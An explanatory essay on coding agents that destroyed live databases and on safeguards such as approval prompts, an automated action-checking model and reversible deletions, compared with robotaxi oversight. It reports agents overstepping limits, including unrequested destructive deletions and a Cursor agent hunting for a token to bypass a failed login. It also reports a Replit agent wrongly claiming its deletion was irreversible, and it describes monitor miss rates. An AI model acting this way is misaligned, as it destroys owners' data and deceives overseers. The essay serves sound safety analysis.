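Something similar happened on July 28, 2026, after a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal project. Older versions of the database tool Prisma sometimes need a second, disposable database, which they wipe at the start of every run without asking. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this reset all 22 tables. Two disappeared because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated files that did not mention them. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer, who recovered or rebuilt most of the content (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1676*).

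The best-documented case happened in February 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, shows what information Claude Code had at each stage. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file".

1. Grigorev wanted to run a new website on the same setup as the course platform. Claude advised him to keep them separate. He overruled it to save $5 to $10 a month.
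2. He had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform started building everything again. He noticed and stopped it.
3. He told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file and pointed Claude to it for comparison.
4. Claude replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform.
5. While deleting duplicates one by one, Claude reported: "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." Grigorev thought this sounded logical and did not step in.

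The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of coursework, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see.

By the fifth step, Claude had the instruction to delete only duplicates and a file that listed what was live. A dry run of the command would have shown that it would delete the course database. Another obvious time to stop and ask was when Claude wrote "I cannot do it." Grigorev had a chance to object, but he didn't know that the state file had changed.

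In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when a login failed. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a password-like token and used one it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

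Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That is weak evidence of its reasoning at the time, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything on request. Its search for a token is better evidence, since it shows the agent looking for a way around a barrier. The agent's written rules banned similar irreversible commands unless the user asked for them, but they did not prevent the deletion. Such rules can also fail when software that shortens the record of a long task drops the user's restrictions.

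The best-known case is older and less well documented. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion erased data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told the owner that it could not undo the deletion, but The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered databases. What an agent says about whether it can repair the damage also needs checking.

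These agents encountered problems that are common in software, such as failed logins and missing files, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs would probably have raised no alarm. A check on the agent's actions would have had a better chance of raising one, because in at least three of the four cases the agent destroyed something nobody had asked it to destroy.

### Do people read what they approve?

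The usual safeguard is to ask the user before each risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through, replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests habituation. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but a safeguard that misses about six in seven dangerous commands is still very weak.

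An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the rate to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product that contains this check. Obviously dangerous commands are also the easiest kind to catch.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the product decides which actions need consent. Reading and searching need no check, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Most other actions go to a second model with more than twenty default rules, such as those against mass deletion or searching for passwords. This model gets the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, which could persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders those actions.

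In an early test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. A taxi that stopped that often would be unusable, but a blocked agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. Cursor has added a similar check and reports that about 7% of chats in that mode are interrupted at least once.

The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

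Users push back when a decision matters, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. It is probably better for an agent to ask once about its plan, and again before each irreversible step, than to ask about every routine command.

Being able to undo an action helps even if nobody was paying attention when it happened. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but not those sent directly by software. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the same delay would have left plenty of time to stop the deletion. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway has since recovered the data and now applies the delay to both kinds of deletion.

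### When thousands of agents meet the same surprise

Agents that share a model can all make the same mistake, as cars with the same software did at closed freeway lanes. A changed error message could cause this. Madden points out that when some database tools block a command, they print a way around the block, such as "Use --force to run this command without user interaction." If an update to a popular tool showed this message to 10,000 agents in one morning, and 1% of them followed it on a live database, 100 databases would be at risk.

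A shared automated check doesn't reduce the risk as much as its average miss rate suggests. The 100 commands are nearly identical, so the check will probably block almost all of them or almost none. If it instead missed 11% of dangerous commands at random, about 11 databases would be lost.

Agents behave less alike than cars do, because their tasks differ and their output is partly random. In the AISI hacking exercise, the same model affected outsiders in only some of its runs. Agents' requests for help are also usually spread across more people. Waymo's cars shared about 70 assistants, while most coding agents have their own user. But if a company leaves 500 agents running overnight under one engineer, all their requests go to that engineer.

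The fallback can do harm if it triggers for many users at once. If a faulty rule blocked a common harmless command, thousands of users would get approval requests, and many would approve them without reading. When Claude Code runs unattended, there is nobody to ask, so repeated blocks end the program. That is safe if the agent is summarising documents, but it can leave a migration half finished.

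### Where cars and agents differ

| | Robotaxi | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where it may act | Approved roads, weather and times | Often wherever its passwords work |
| How fast it can do damage | Limited by speed and distance | Seconds, possibly in many places at once |
| Cost of stopping | Can cause a crash or block an ambulance | Usually small between steps |
| Undoing a mistake | Impossible after a collision | Often possible with preparation |
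| Asking for help | Short questions with live video | Full explanation in words |
| Public record | Companies must report crashes | Mostly accounts that owners choose to publish |

An owner can limit an agent's domain by restricting which folders and passwords it can use, but an agent can still cross software boundaries by accident. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment in which some folders were links to live files elsewhere. The agent treated the links as ordinary folders and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. The links were the software equivalent of an unmapped hazard, and permission to write only to the test folders might have limited the damage.

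Speed is the main constraint on human help, because nobody can step in during a nine-second deletion. The agent has to get approval before deleting, or the deletion has to be reversible.

Reporting isn't mandatory, so it is hard to judge how common these accidents are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count has no denominator, so it can't show a rate, and Cyera sells protection against such accidents.

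### Lessons that Cummings draws from cars

Missy Cummings, the George Mason University professor who called for regulation of remote assistance, has argued for years that driverless cars hold lessons for AI in general. She set them out in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, after a period at the US road safety regulator. Cummings, in *Deploying AI*, lists five for any algorithm that makes decisions:

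- Human errors in operation give way to human errors in coding.
- The ways in which AI fails can be surprising.
- Estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty.
- Maintaining AI matters as much as creating it.
- Organisations should consider the effects on the whole system.

The first fits the deleted databases well, since Railway's engineers had built a deletion command with no delay. Madden goes too far in calling such accidents failures of the tools, not of the agents. Better tools would have limited the damage at PocketOS, but their absence doesn't explain why the agent used a token it had not been given for the job.

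The evidence on her third point is mixed. The automated check, a kind of statistical estimate, recognised dangerous commands far better than distracted people did. It did worse at working out what a user had agreed to, which is closer to what most people mean by judgement.

*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) blamed many failures on AI's lack of contextual reasoning and called for certification before public release. Models have improved a great deal since then. Claude reasoned well about context when it advised Grigorev to keep his two projects separate, but the same agent later deleted the platform. The problem now is less that models lack this ability than that they apply it unreliably. Certification is also harder for an agent with no fixed domain, though a regulator or buyer could certify an agent for one job with a fixed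 set of permissions.

Cummings, a former fighter pilot, recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) military accidents in which crews were unsure whether they or the computer had control. Grigorev was in a similar position when he approved a cleanup without knowing what it would now delete.

Philip Koopman's proposal that a car should wait for human confirmation after hitting a pedestrian is also easy to apply to general-purpose agents. An agent that suspects it has deleted something important should stop making changes, because new data can overwrite what a specialist might still recover. Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse. The agent in the July case did stop, so agents can do this, though not yet reliably.

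### Does the comparison mislead?

A critic could argue that studying robotaxis draws attention to the wrong problem. A robotaxi has one job, almost everyone agrees on what counts as failure, and its hardest moments involve interpreting a scene. For a general-purpose agent, the hardest part is often knowing what the user wants and what it may touch. The failed login at PocketOS, for example, was easy to interpret. On this view, engineers who learn from cars will build detectors for strange inputs when they should be restricting passwords and making deletions reversible.

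This is right about PocketOS, but the car records don't support novelty detectors either, since only one of the six recalls was clearly a case for a novelty alarm. Removing an agent's access to live databases works like Waymo's fastest remedy, which was to limit where its cars could drive.

The comparison with robotaxis is weaker for numbers. Engineers can't use a threshold for stopping on a freeway to decide when an agent should stop while working on a database, and they can't predict how often agents will meet odd hazards from how often cars do. The comparison also fails for deliberate workarounds. None of the cars in the recall reports looked for another way to do something that a barrier had prevented, so engineers can't learn from their records how often an agent will do so or how to train it not to.
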